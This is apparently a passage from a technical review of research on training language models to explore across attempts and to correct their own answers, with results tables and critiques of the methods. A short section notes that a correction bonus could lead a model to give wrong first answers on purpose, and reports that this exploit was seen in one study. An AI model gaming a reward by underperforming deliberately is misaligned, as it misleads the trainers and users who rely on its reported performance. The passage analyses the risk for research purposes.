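Yang and colleagues reward each game by how much its score improves on the previous game's. Scores of 0, 0, 1 give rewards of 0, 0, 1, while scores of 1, 0, 0 give rewards of 1, −1, 0. Without a discount, the rewards add up to the last game's score, so training gives no incentive to play well early on. But their experiments used a discount factor of 0.6, which leaves the first game's score with a weight of 0.4 in the return for that game's moves.

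Against a tic-tac-toe program that chooses moves by simulating 100 continuations, MAGE succeeded in 67.2% of its tests, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. Results on Kuhn poker did not distinguish the methods, since MAGE and GiGPO both scored 65.6% and the untrained model scored 64.8%. On Webshop, MAGE improved from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth.

Against a stronger tic-tac-toe program that it had not faced in training, MAGE's draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of adaptation to a new opponent, but their success rates count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded. If they counted draws in the same way, three independent games at 81.2% would reach 99.3% without any learning. Perfect play also never loses at tic-tac-toe, so a model can do well here without distinguishing between opponents. Their comparison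 of training groups is better evidence. Success was 67.2% when the games compared with one another during training shared a type of opponent, and 54.7% when they mixed types. This supports the training recipe but doesn't show what the model infers about its opponent.

### Training the instructions and leaving the weights alone

*META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights of both its models fixed. Gemini 3 Flash attempts the task, and between attempts GPT-5 reads the record and rewrites Gemini's instructions. The method learns a page of advice for GPT-5 on how to do this rewriting. To improve the page, a program runs a series of attempts at a training task, and a language model reads the result and proposes a revision. The revision replaces the old page if it does better on a set of validation tasks.

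The score for a series is

$$\frac{\sum_k k\,J_k}{J_{\max}\sum_k k},$$

where J_k is the reward in attempt k and J_max the highest possible reward. In a series of six, the last attempt counts six times as much as the first. The tests were Jericho (text adventure games), WebArena-Lite (tasks on websites) and the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench.

| Test | Acting model alone | With untrained advice | With learned advice |
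|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho, training games | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.396 |
| Jericho, new games | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
| WebArena-Lite, new sites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| τ²-bench, new domain | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.583 |

The last two columns use the same two models, so only the advice differs. Most of the gain on the training games came from one game, *Detective*, and knowledge of that game could have leaked into the advice. The gains on new games are more convincing, and they appeared in all three games. According to the advice, which is readable, the second model should check whether a failure came from bad instructions or from the acting model ignoring good ones, and should record each finding with the conditions under which it held. When the best strategy so far is strong, the second model should place uncertain tests "where failure sacrifices as little reliable score as possible".

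Lou and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B as the second model and trained its weights with GRPO for comparison. On the new games, GRPO raised the score from 0.168 to 0.174, while learned advice raised it to 0.232 with fewer than a fifth as many runs. A general rule for learning between attempts can therefore be written as plain text, at least when a capable model follows it. This makes it more plausible that training could find such a rule, though it doesn't settle what LaMer's weights contain.

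Other multi-attempt studies mainly concern transfer. Lin and colleagues left reflection prompts out of ORBIT to isolate the effect of training over several attempts, and *LatentGym* (2026) is a testbed for carrying experience from one task to another.

### Varied play is not the same as seeking information

Jiang and colleagues claim in their paper's title that the training induces exploration. Their evidence, besides the success rates, is that LaMer's play is more varied than GiGPO's. They sampled several attempts at each instance, grouped the identical ones and calculated the entropy of the groups. The untrained model had the highest entropy, GiGPO had the lowest, and LaMer was in between.

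The untrained model is evidence against this inference, since it played in the most varied way and won 4.5% of its Minesweeper games. Entropy also fails as a measure when exploration follows a plan. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on eleven arms always pulled the informative arm first, so it explored perfectly with no variety in its first move. Conversely, a player who picks at random among four equally good routes to a kitchen has two bits of entropy but learns nothing from any of them. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues that invalid lines of reasoning far outnumber valid ones, so high entropy may only mean that a model has many ways of being wrong.

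In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld with a bonus for attempts that visited different places from the others in the group. Their measure of variety rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while success fell slightly, from 91.6% to 90.5%. When asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the GiGPO model took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the new model used three routes. The variety helped when the researchers made some locations unavailable. In that test, a model trained with a larger bonus succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 77.9% for GiGPO. Because the bonus did not reward finding anything out, the model learned alternative routes but not to seek information.

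Exploring for information and exploring at random are separable in people, too. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit a region at the front of the brain. Their volunteers explored less for information, but their random exploration stayed the same.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the word "curiosity" for systems that predict how their environment will respond, choose actions that should improve those predictions, and keep the improvement after the context is gone. A reflection stored in memory doesn't meet that standard, because it changes what the model does next without making it choose actions for what they will reveal. In-context exploration doesn't require all of this. A model trained on total reward can learn to seek information without a separate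 prediction score, as the two-arm game showed, and what it learns about one instance need not outlast that instance. The paper also says that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, we should conclude that curiosity has not been demonstrated, rather than that it is absent.

They propose a test that would suit LaMer, which checks whether the model prefers the more informative action among those of similar value for the task. In Minesweeper, researchers could set up boards with two cells equally likely to hide a mine, one of which would reveal much more about the rest of the board, and count how often the model opens that one. They could also swap the notes between models, giving the GiGPO model's second attempt the notes from a LaMer first attempt and the reverse. If LaMer's first attempts gather more information, both models should do better with LaMer's notes.

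## Training a model to correct its own answer

In MR-Search, the model could look up new documents before answering again. Intrinsic self-correction gives it nothing new between attempts: no score, no search results and no reply from an environment. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models of that time could do this when prompted. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for at most two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from such reviews, but they had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model got it right. Huang and colleagues ran the reviews with and without this check, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA):

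| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, stopping when right | Reviewed twice, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The check keeps every right answer and gives the model more tries at the questions it missed, which would help even a model that guessed. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it hadn't tried, two more tries would have found half of the missed answers and raised its score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. Without the check, GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning.

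Reviewing also requires extra responses, so a fair comparison is with other methods that use the same number. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each problem over nine responses got 83.0% right, while a majority vote among nine independent responses got 88.2%.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe, a method that trains one model to answer and then correct itself. They measure accuracy at the first and second attempts, and two flows between them. One is the share of problems that go from wrong to right (repaired), and the other is the share that go from right to wrong (spoiled). Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash had these results on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems:

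$$52.6\% + 4.6\% - 15.8\% = 41.4\%.$$

The first number is accuracy at the first attempt, and the last is accuracy at the second. The model corrected about one in ten of its wrong answers and changed three in ten of its right answers to wrong ones. For the second attempt, the model was told that there might be an error, but not whether there was one.

If a is the accuracy at the first attempt, r the fraction of wrong answers the model repairs and s the fraction of right answers it spoils, a second attempt helps only when

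$$(1-a)\,r > a\,s.$$

Raising accuracy through self-correction gets harder as models improve. A model that is right 90% of the time and changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to correct 45% of its wrong answers to break even.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend this to many rounds. If a model repairs a constant share r of its wrong answers and spoils a constant share s of its right ones in each round, its accuracy approaches r/(r + s) wherever it starts. That limit is about 24% for the untrained Gemini model and about 86% for the model trained with SCoRe, whose r was 14.5% and s was 2.3%. In a test of ten attempts, however, the trained model's accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then levelled off. Kumar and colleagues suspect that its responses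 become less like those it trained on. Problems still wrong after one correction are also likely to be the hardest to repair, so r would fall from round to round.

### Why examples of correction weren't enough

Kumar and colleagues first tried two forms of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own data, STaR and Pair-SFT. STaR trains only on runs in which the model corrected a wrong answer. Pair-SFT trains on wrong answers, each joined to a separately sampled right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The last row shows SCoRe for comparison.

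| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The basic STaR examples always replace a wrong answer, so they never show the model when to keep an answer. After training on them, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which the right answer is kept had the opposite effect. With these added, the model trained with Pair-SFT didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong among the 500 answers.

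Another problem was that the mistakes in the examples came from the original model, and fine-tuning changes which mistakes a model makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers, including answers to problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting its own answers.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on answers it has just written. But when Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the two attempts, accuracy rose on both and the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt, which they call behaviour collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The second solution works on familiar problems but leaves the model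 unable to fix mistakes on new ones.

*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) points out that repairs are also too rare for a model to learn much from them alone. If a model repairs 4.6% of its answers, sixteen tries contain fewer than one repair on average. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) found the same collapse in models that write code to reproduce a chart. After one form of training, the model repeated its first output in 63% of samples and improved its score by only 0.05% on average.

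### Two stages and a bonus

In SCoRe's first stage, the model is rewarded only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempt close to the original model's. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. On MATH, it has ten times the weight of the general penalty on both attempts. The model can't increase its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to give a better second answer after an ordinary, often flawed, first one. *MM-ReCoder* also found it best to train the second output alone and then both together.

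In the second stage, both attempts earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second also gets a bonus for progress. Its total is

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for correctness at the two attempts and α is 10.

| First answer | Second answer | Second attempt's reward without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
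| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 |

With the bonus, correcting a wrong answer earns 11 points more than leaving it wrong, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one earns 11 points less than keeping it. Without the bonus, each difference is 1 point.

Suppose the model's first answer has a 30% chance of being right, and if it is wrong, a different answer has a 50% chance of being right. Keeping the answer earns 0.30 on average, with or without the bonus. Changing it earns 0.35 without the bonus and 0.7 × 0.5 × 11 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.85 with it. The bonus therefore increases the advantage of changing from 0.05 to 0.55, again by a factor of 11.

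This holds in general because the second attempt's total equals 11r₂ − 10r₁, and r₁ is already fixed when that attempt begins, so −10r₁ is only a baseline. The bonus therefore makes correcting matter much more than the first answer's reward and the KL penalty, but doesn't change when correcting is worthwhile. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as pushing the model away from answering once and repeating that answer. A larger weight on the second attempt could have that effect, but by this reasoning, multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11 should work about as well. They didn't report that comparison.

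### What the 15.6 points measure

SCoRe's headline result on MATH is a 15.6-percentage-point improvement in self-correction. Before training, the model's second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than its first, and after training it was 4.4 points more accurate. A model that always repeated its first answer would show an 11.2-point improvement by this measure, because both attempts would be equally accurate. Most of SCoRe's improvement comes from changing fewer correct answers to incorrect ones. The share of problems where this happened fell by 14.4 points, while the share where the model corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points.

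The net gain of 4.4 points is still progress. On 500 problems, the model corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong, which would be very unlikely if it were changing answers blindly. First-attempt accuracy also improved by 7.4 points, which left fewer wrong answers to correct.

Training for code gave a larger gain in repairs. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python problems and tested it on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. The share of problems it repaired on the second attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share it spoiled fell from 4.9% to 3.0%, so the improvement from first to second attempt grew from 3.0 to 12.2 points. Pair-SFT did almost as well as SCoRe at fixing another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts when it corrected its own.

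The ablations on MATH compare versions of the method with one part removed or replaced:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Single-attempt training | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Training on two attempts clearly matters, since the model trained on single attempts did worse when asked to correct itself. The evidence for the first stage and the bonus is weaker. Removing either one shrank the gap by about two points, or roughly ten problems, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

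With SCoRe, combining self-correction with voting also improved accuracy more than voting alone when both used 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

### Could the bonus teach a weak first answer?

If training credited the first attempt with all the reward that followed, a model could learn to collect the bonus by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. The total for both attempts would be r₁ + r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁), or 11r₂ − 9r₁. Two right answers would earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11.

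SCoRe prevents this by scoring each attempt only on its own reward. The discount between attempts is zero, so the bonus never counts towards the first answer, which earns 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. The KL penalty also helps, especially in the first stage. But the two attempts share the same weights, so heavy training on the second could still accidentally lower accuracy on the first. On MATH, first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, just short of the 61.8% from single-attempt training. On HumanEval, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

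In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report that a model exploited a correction reward in this way in their own experiments, and they now check for it. They also reran SCoRe training on two open models. Qwen3-8B's average first-attempt accuracy on nine tests rose from 53.3% to 55.3%, about as much as with other training methods. Gemma-2 9B's rose from 27.0% to 32.9%, while the other methods reached about 37%. The Gemma model spent half of its training in the stage that limits changes to the first answer, which could explain the shortfall even if the model did not learn to give weak first answers.

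### A second attempt without new information

Training for self-correction is similar to training for exploration. In both, the model has to act differently depending on its context, and one behaviour is worthwhile only if another is already good enough, as with trying arm B in the two-arm game. Changing an answer helps only if the model can tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to satisfy the inequality above.

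Pulling a bandit arm returns a payout that depends on hidden facts, so it can change what a player should believe. A model's first answer, however, depends only on the question and on chance in the sampling, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would learn nothing from seeing it. The information gain is zero for such a reasoner, which leaves no reason to give a first answer for what it reveals. SCoRe's discount of zero is therefore more reasonable here than it would be in Minesweeper, where LaMer gives the first attempt credit for what the model discovers.

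Real models have limited time, and a second attempt lets them do more computation. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculated the product, 192, but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24, which leaves a remainder of 3. The question already contained everything needed to find the answer. The trained model also tended to write out more steps in some calculations, which would make errors less likely and easier to find.

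### Learning when to try again

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a few months before SCoRe, introduced RISE, a method that trains a model to improve its answer over up to five attempts. The model first makes several attempts at a problem. At each step, the trainer samples several possible next answers and keeps the best, or takes a better one from a stronger model. The model then learns to reproduce these improvements, with more weight on those with higher rewards, and the process repeats with the updated model. Using only data from the model itself, RISE raised scores on GSM8K by 8.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.6 points for Mistral 7B.

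These gains don't measure self-correction alone. RISE's prompt for another attempt tells the model that its previous answer is wrong, whether or not it is, so the model isn't asked to judge whether the answer needs correcting. In the tests without an answer checker, RISE takes a majority vote over all attempts so far, which protects right answers from later changes and can raise accuracy even if the attempts don't improve.

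Two methods from 2025 train a model to decide whether to revise its answer. In one of them, *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model solves a problem, verifies its solution, and repeats both steps until it judges a solution right. It therefore risks replacing a right answer only if it misjudges that answer as wrong, and it retries a wrong answer only if it notices the error.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 to 5,000 examples, each of which chains some of the model's own wrong solutions to a right one, with a verdict after each solution. The loss excludes the wrong solutions, so the model learns to recognize them without learning to produce them. Reinforcement learning follows, in one of two versions. The first rewards only the final answer, while the second gives each solution and each verdict 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not.

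Ma and colleagues also compared two ways for a model to verify its first answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again, it accepted 91% of correct answers but caught only 57% of wrong ones. When it checked the answer without solving the problem again, it accepted 83% of correct answers and caught 68% of wrong ones. They chose the second method because it is less biased towards accepting the model's first answer.

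With this model, accuracy on MATH rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after the supervised stage and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning on final answers. The first gain is weak evidence of self-correction, because the starting model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%, and fine-tuning on the same amount of long reasoning from a stronger model gave 80.2%. After reinforcement learning, the model also corrected wrong answers more often and changed correct answers to wrong ones less often, which is more relevant to self-correction. It makes all its attempts within one long response, so it can also choose how many to make.

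*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains a model first to verify its answers and then to correct them, using preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning. At the end of an answer, the model writes either a marker that ends the response or one that starts a revision. It first learns to prefer ending after right answers and revising after wrong ones, and then learns to follow the revision marker with a correct solution from the dataset. ReVISE also uses the probability of the ending marker as a measure of confidence to weight votes. With one answer per problem, it reached 33.6% on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 30.8% for fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it gained 1.9 points on GSM8K. ReVISE seems to help a little, but the final accuracies don't show how much of the gain comes from correction and how much from better first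 answers.

### When reward alone isn't enough

Reinforcement learning needs some successful corrections to reinforce, and a model may produce hardly any. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to three models on Korean maths problems, rewarding right answers and the required format. They then gave each trained model 100 wrong solutions from each of two tests and counted how often it found and fixed the error.

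| Model | Accuracy gain, GSM8K and MATH | Wrong solutions corrected, GSM8K and MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1, 0.2 | 4%, 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4, 0.2 | 7%, 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7, 3.4 | 2%, 29% |

Qwen3-8B, which its developers had trained to reason at length, was a partial exception on MATH. Kim and colleagues argue that the models could reason in English but couldn't connect Korean questions to that ability. Reinforcement learning worked better after they fine-tuned the parts of the network most involved in processing Korean, using worked corrections that move from English into Korean. Unlike SCoRe's, the reward did not specifically favor corrections, so the experiment shows the limits of rewarding final answers, not of reinforcement learning in general.

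A model may also have an ability to correct errors that it doesn't use on its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

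A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it recovers from an error when the error is in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary fine-tuning data, in which the typical response contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of long reasoning, the typical response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

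Tsui planted these errors, though, and the models might not have made many of them on their own. When he showed models their own natural errors as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Attributing the error to a user therefore doesn't help with most real mistakes, and the model may lack the knowledge to correct them.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They argue that the blind spot appears when a disturbance in the network's internal state fails to shrink as the model writes, which they express as a growth factor ρ of at least 1. They say a word like "Wait" works only if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word with an effect would work whenever the blind spot exists. Their proof also contradicts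 the stated condition, because it derives the inequality in the opposite direction. The theory doesn't yet explain Tsui's measurements, which don't depend on it.

### Correction under challenge

Knowing when to change an answer should also help when someone else disputes it. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this with 327 questions and 17 challengers, most of them other language models. Each challenger wrote an argument against the original model's answer, and every trained version then received the same first answers and arguments. The table shows how often each version kept a right answer against a wrong challenge, and how often it accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer.

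| Model and training | Keeps right answers | Accepts right challenges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |

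SCoRe made little difference on Qwen and a small one on Gemma. It had trained the models to respond to a general remark that there might be an error, not to a detailed argument for another answer. In Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, Self-Disagreement, the model answers, writes the strongest case it can against its answer, judges whether that case is right, and then answers again. Training rewards both answers and the judgment, and it penalizes giving up a right answer and rejecting a valid challenge equally.

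On Qwen, much of the effect is a general shift towards rejecting challenges, since the model also rejected many more that were correct. Its average rose by only 5 points, compared with 17 on Gemma. A version of the Qwen model that had to give a ruling but received no reward for it averaged 74.6%, so practice against an opposing argument seems to matter more than a reward for judging it.

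## Search and correction within a single answer

In S²R, a single response contains several solutions and checks on them. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, do the same without a fixed format. For example, a model may try a substitution, find that it doesn't help, switch to another method and check the result. One can view each method it tries as a separate attempt at the same task instance, with earlier attempts still in the context, as in LaMer.

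Searching within a single answer differs from exploring an environment because the model gets no outside feedback. A model that clicks on a mine in Minesweeper sees its mistake immediately, but a model that writes a wrong line of algebra has to find the error itself. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A tool's output can expose an error that the model had no doubts about, while a model reasoning alone has only its own text to check. Whether more tries help therefore depends on how well the model judges its own work.

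### Rewarding progress before the answer

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested whether long reasoning makes steady progress. They used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They split its responses into segments wherever it wrote something like "Wait" or "Alternatively", cut the reasoning off after a given number of segments, and told the model to answer from what it had. In responses with 6 to 10 segments, accuracy rose with each segment. In responses with 41 to 45, it often stayed flat and sometimes fell. The longest responses presumably came from harder problems, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a majority vote among a few answers forced partway through did better than letting the model continue.

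Their training method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), turns this test into a reward. Let J_j be the model's chance of being right if it had to answer after segment j. The segment earns a bonus proportional to J_j − J_{j−1}, on top of the usual reward for the final answer. The trainer cuts a response off at a random point and samples some continuations that answer at once and others that go on reasoning. If the continuations that go on reasoning do no better than those that answer at once, the extra reasoning has made no progress.

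The bonus stands in for a form of regret, which here adds up the chance of success lost at each point in the reasoning:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big(J^*_j - J_j\big)\Big),$$

where J*_j is the chance of success of the best possible policy with the same number of segments. Nobody knows J*_j, so training can't minimize this regret directly. To compare trained models, Qu and colleagues set it to 1 and measured the regret over tokens instead of segments, because different models write segments of different lengths.

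Suppose the chances of a correct answer after each of four segments are 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The second segment earns no bonus, the third earns 0.3 and the fourth 0.4. Against a perfect policy, the regret is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.2. A response that made the same progress one segment sooner, with chances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, would have a regret of 1.5. Neither a reward for the final answer nor the total bonus can distinguish the two responses, since both end at 0.9 and earn a total bonus of 0.7. MRT's objective favours the faster response because it credits each segment only with the immediate rise it brings.

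A drawback is that the second segment earns no bonus even though it may have made the later rise possible by ruling out a tempting but wrong method. Only the reward for the final answer can reinforce that segment. MRT is more lenient than SCoRe in another way, though, because a segment containing a wrong answer can still earn a bonus if it improves the model's best guess afterwards.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems for two models with 1.5 billion parameters:

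| Starting model | Before training | Final answer only (GRPO) | GRPO with length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | not reported | 47.1% |

MRT gained two to three times as much as GRPO, but its lead was only about one point. Its largest lead on any one set was 2.7 points, with DeepScaleR on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. That is equivalent to less than one of the competition's 30 problems. Both starting models had already learned to reason at length, which left less for further training to add.

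The savings in tokens are clearer. Qu and colleagues took majority votes among several responses and counted the tokens needed to reach a given accuracy. GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many as MRT, and on the 2024 AIME the untrained R1-Distill model needed five times as many as MRT. Individual responses stayed at around 5,000 tokens during training on AIME problems, so much of the saving must come from needing fewer responses. Penalizing length directly shortened responses but lowered accuracy.

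### When longer search pays

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, then asked why reasoning models gain so little from thinking for longer than they did in training. The open models they tested did almost no better on the 2025 AIME when their limit rose from 16,000 tokens to 32,000. The paper's explanation starts from a simplified picture of search. Suppose each try at a problem fails with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A model that always recognizes a right answer fails after ten tries only if all ten are wrong, which happens about 11% of the time (0.8^10). A model that can't tell right from wrong must pick one of its ten answers at random, so it still fails 80% of the time. More tries therefore help only if the model can check an answer more reliably than it can find one.

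To test this, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Finding the equation requires search, but checking it takes only a line of arithmetic. In the other task, the model multiplies two five-digit numbers, and checking the product is about as much work as calculating it. Reinforcement learning made responses to Countdown longer, and accuracy kept rising at 8 to 16 times the training length. On multiplication, 16 times the training length raised accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points.

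They then supplied the missing skill by fine-tuning the model, before reinforcement learning, on correct multiplications that stronger models had written with checks on the intermediate steps. During reinforcement learning, responses then grew longer and accuracy improved with length, much as in Countdown. But the examples also showed the model how to multiply, so checking wasn't the only thing that changed. A cleaner comparison would fine-tune a second model on the same multiplications with the checks removed.

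Penalties for wrong answers can also lengthen the search. When a response is wrong, GRPO makes every token in it less likely, including the one that ends the response. Some of that probability goes to words that continue the search, such as "Wait". If the longer response then reaches a right answer and the model recognizes it, the reward reinforces the whole search. Setlur and colleagues trained another model without these penalties, so it learned only from right answers. On Countdown, the number of tries stopped growing and accuracy was lower. On multiplication without the added checks, removing the penalties made little difference.

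The token limit during training can undo this effect, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. Training on hard problems with a low limit teaches the model to give up early. A high limit also causes problems, because learning from very long responses is noisy. A model trained on easy problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens did not improve when its limit at test time was raised from 8,000 to 32,000. Another model, trained with a limit of 16,000, did worse when tested at 16,000 than one trained with a limit of 8,000.

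The e3 method therefore raises difficulty and token limit together. For each set of problems, it picks the smallest limit B, above some sensible minimum, at which doubling the limit would improve the current model's score by no more than a fixed factor:

$$J(2B) \le \kappa\, J(B), \qquad \kappa = 1.2.$$

If a model scored 30% with 4,000 tokens, 40% with 8,000 and 44% with 16,000, the rule would exclude 4,000, because 40 is more than 1.2 × 30, and select 8,000, because 44 is less than 1.2 × 40. Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones at 16,000.

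| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, best of 32 | HMMT 2025, one try | HMMT 2025, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35.5% | 65.2% | 22.2% | 54.9% |
| After e3 | 43.8% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 56.1% |

HMMT is a student competition run by Harvard and MIT. Accuracy on both exams kept rising as the token limit increased to 32,000, twice the longest limit used in training. On the AIME, this worked better than adding "Wait" to force the model to continue. The researchers take the best-of-32 scores as a sign that the model discovers new solutions instead of only repeating its best old ones more often. That evidence is weak, because 2 points on the AIME is less than one problem. Most of the gain in AIME accuracy came from more reliably solving problems that the original model could already sometimes solve.

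Countdown provides better evidence that the model uses its context. Setlur and colleagues found that earlier tries increasingly affected the probability of the next one as training progressed, which wouldn't happen if the tries were independent guesses. They also found that the model learned not to repeat the equation it had just tried. In that respect, its search resembles in-context exploration, except that the feedback comes from the model's own arithmetic rather than from the environment.

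### Recovery from planted errors

Checking an equation in Countdown is an easy case. To see how well models notice mistakes in ordinary reasoning, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted some. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, Llama 3.1 405B inserted an error, such as a moved decimal point or a changed operator, and the first model carried on as if it had written the error itself. In a second version, the opening came from another model. These are the shares of GSM8K problems that still ended with the right answer:

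| Model | No planted error | Error in own reasoning | Error in another model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

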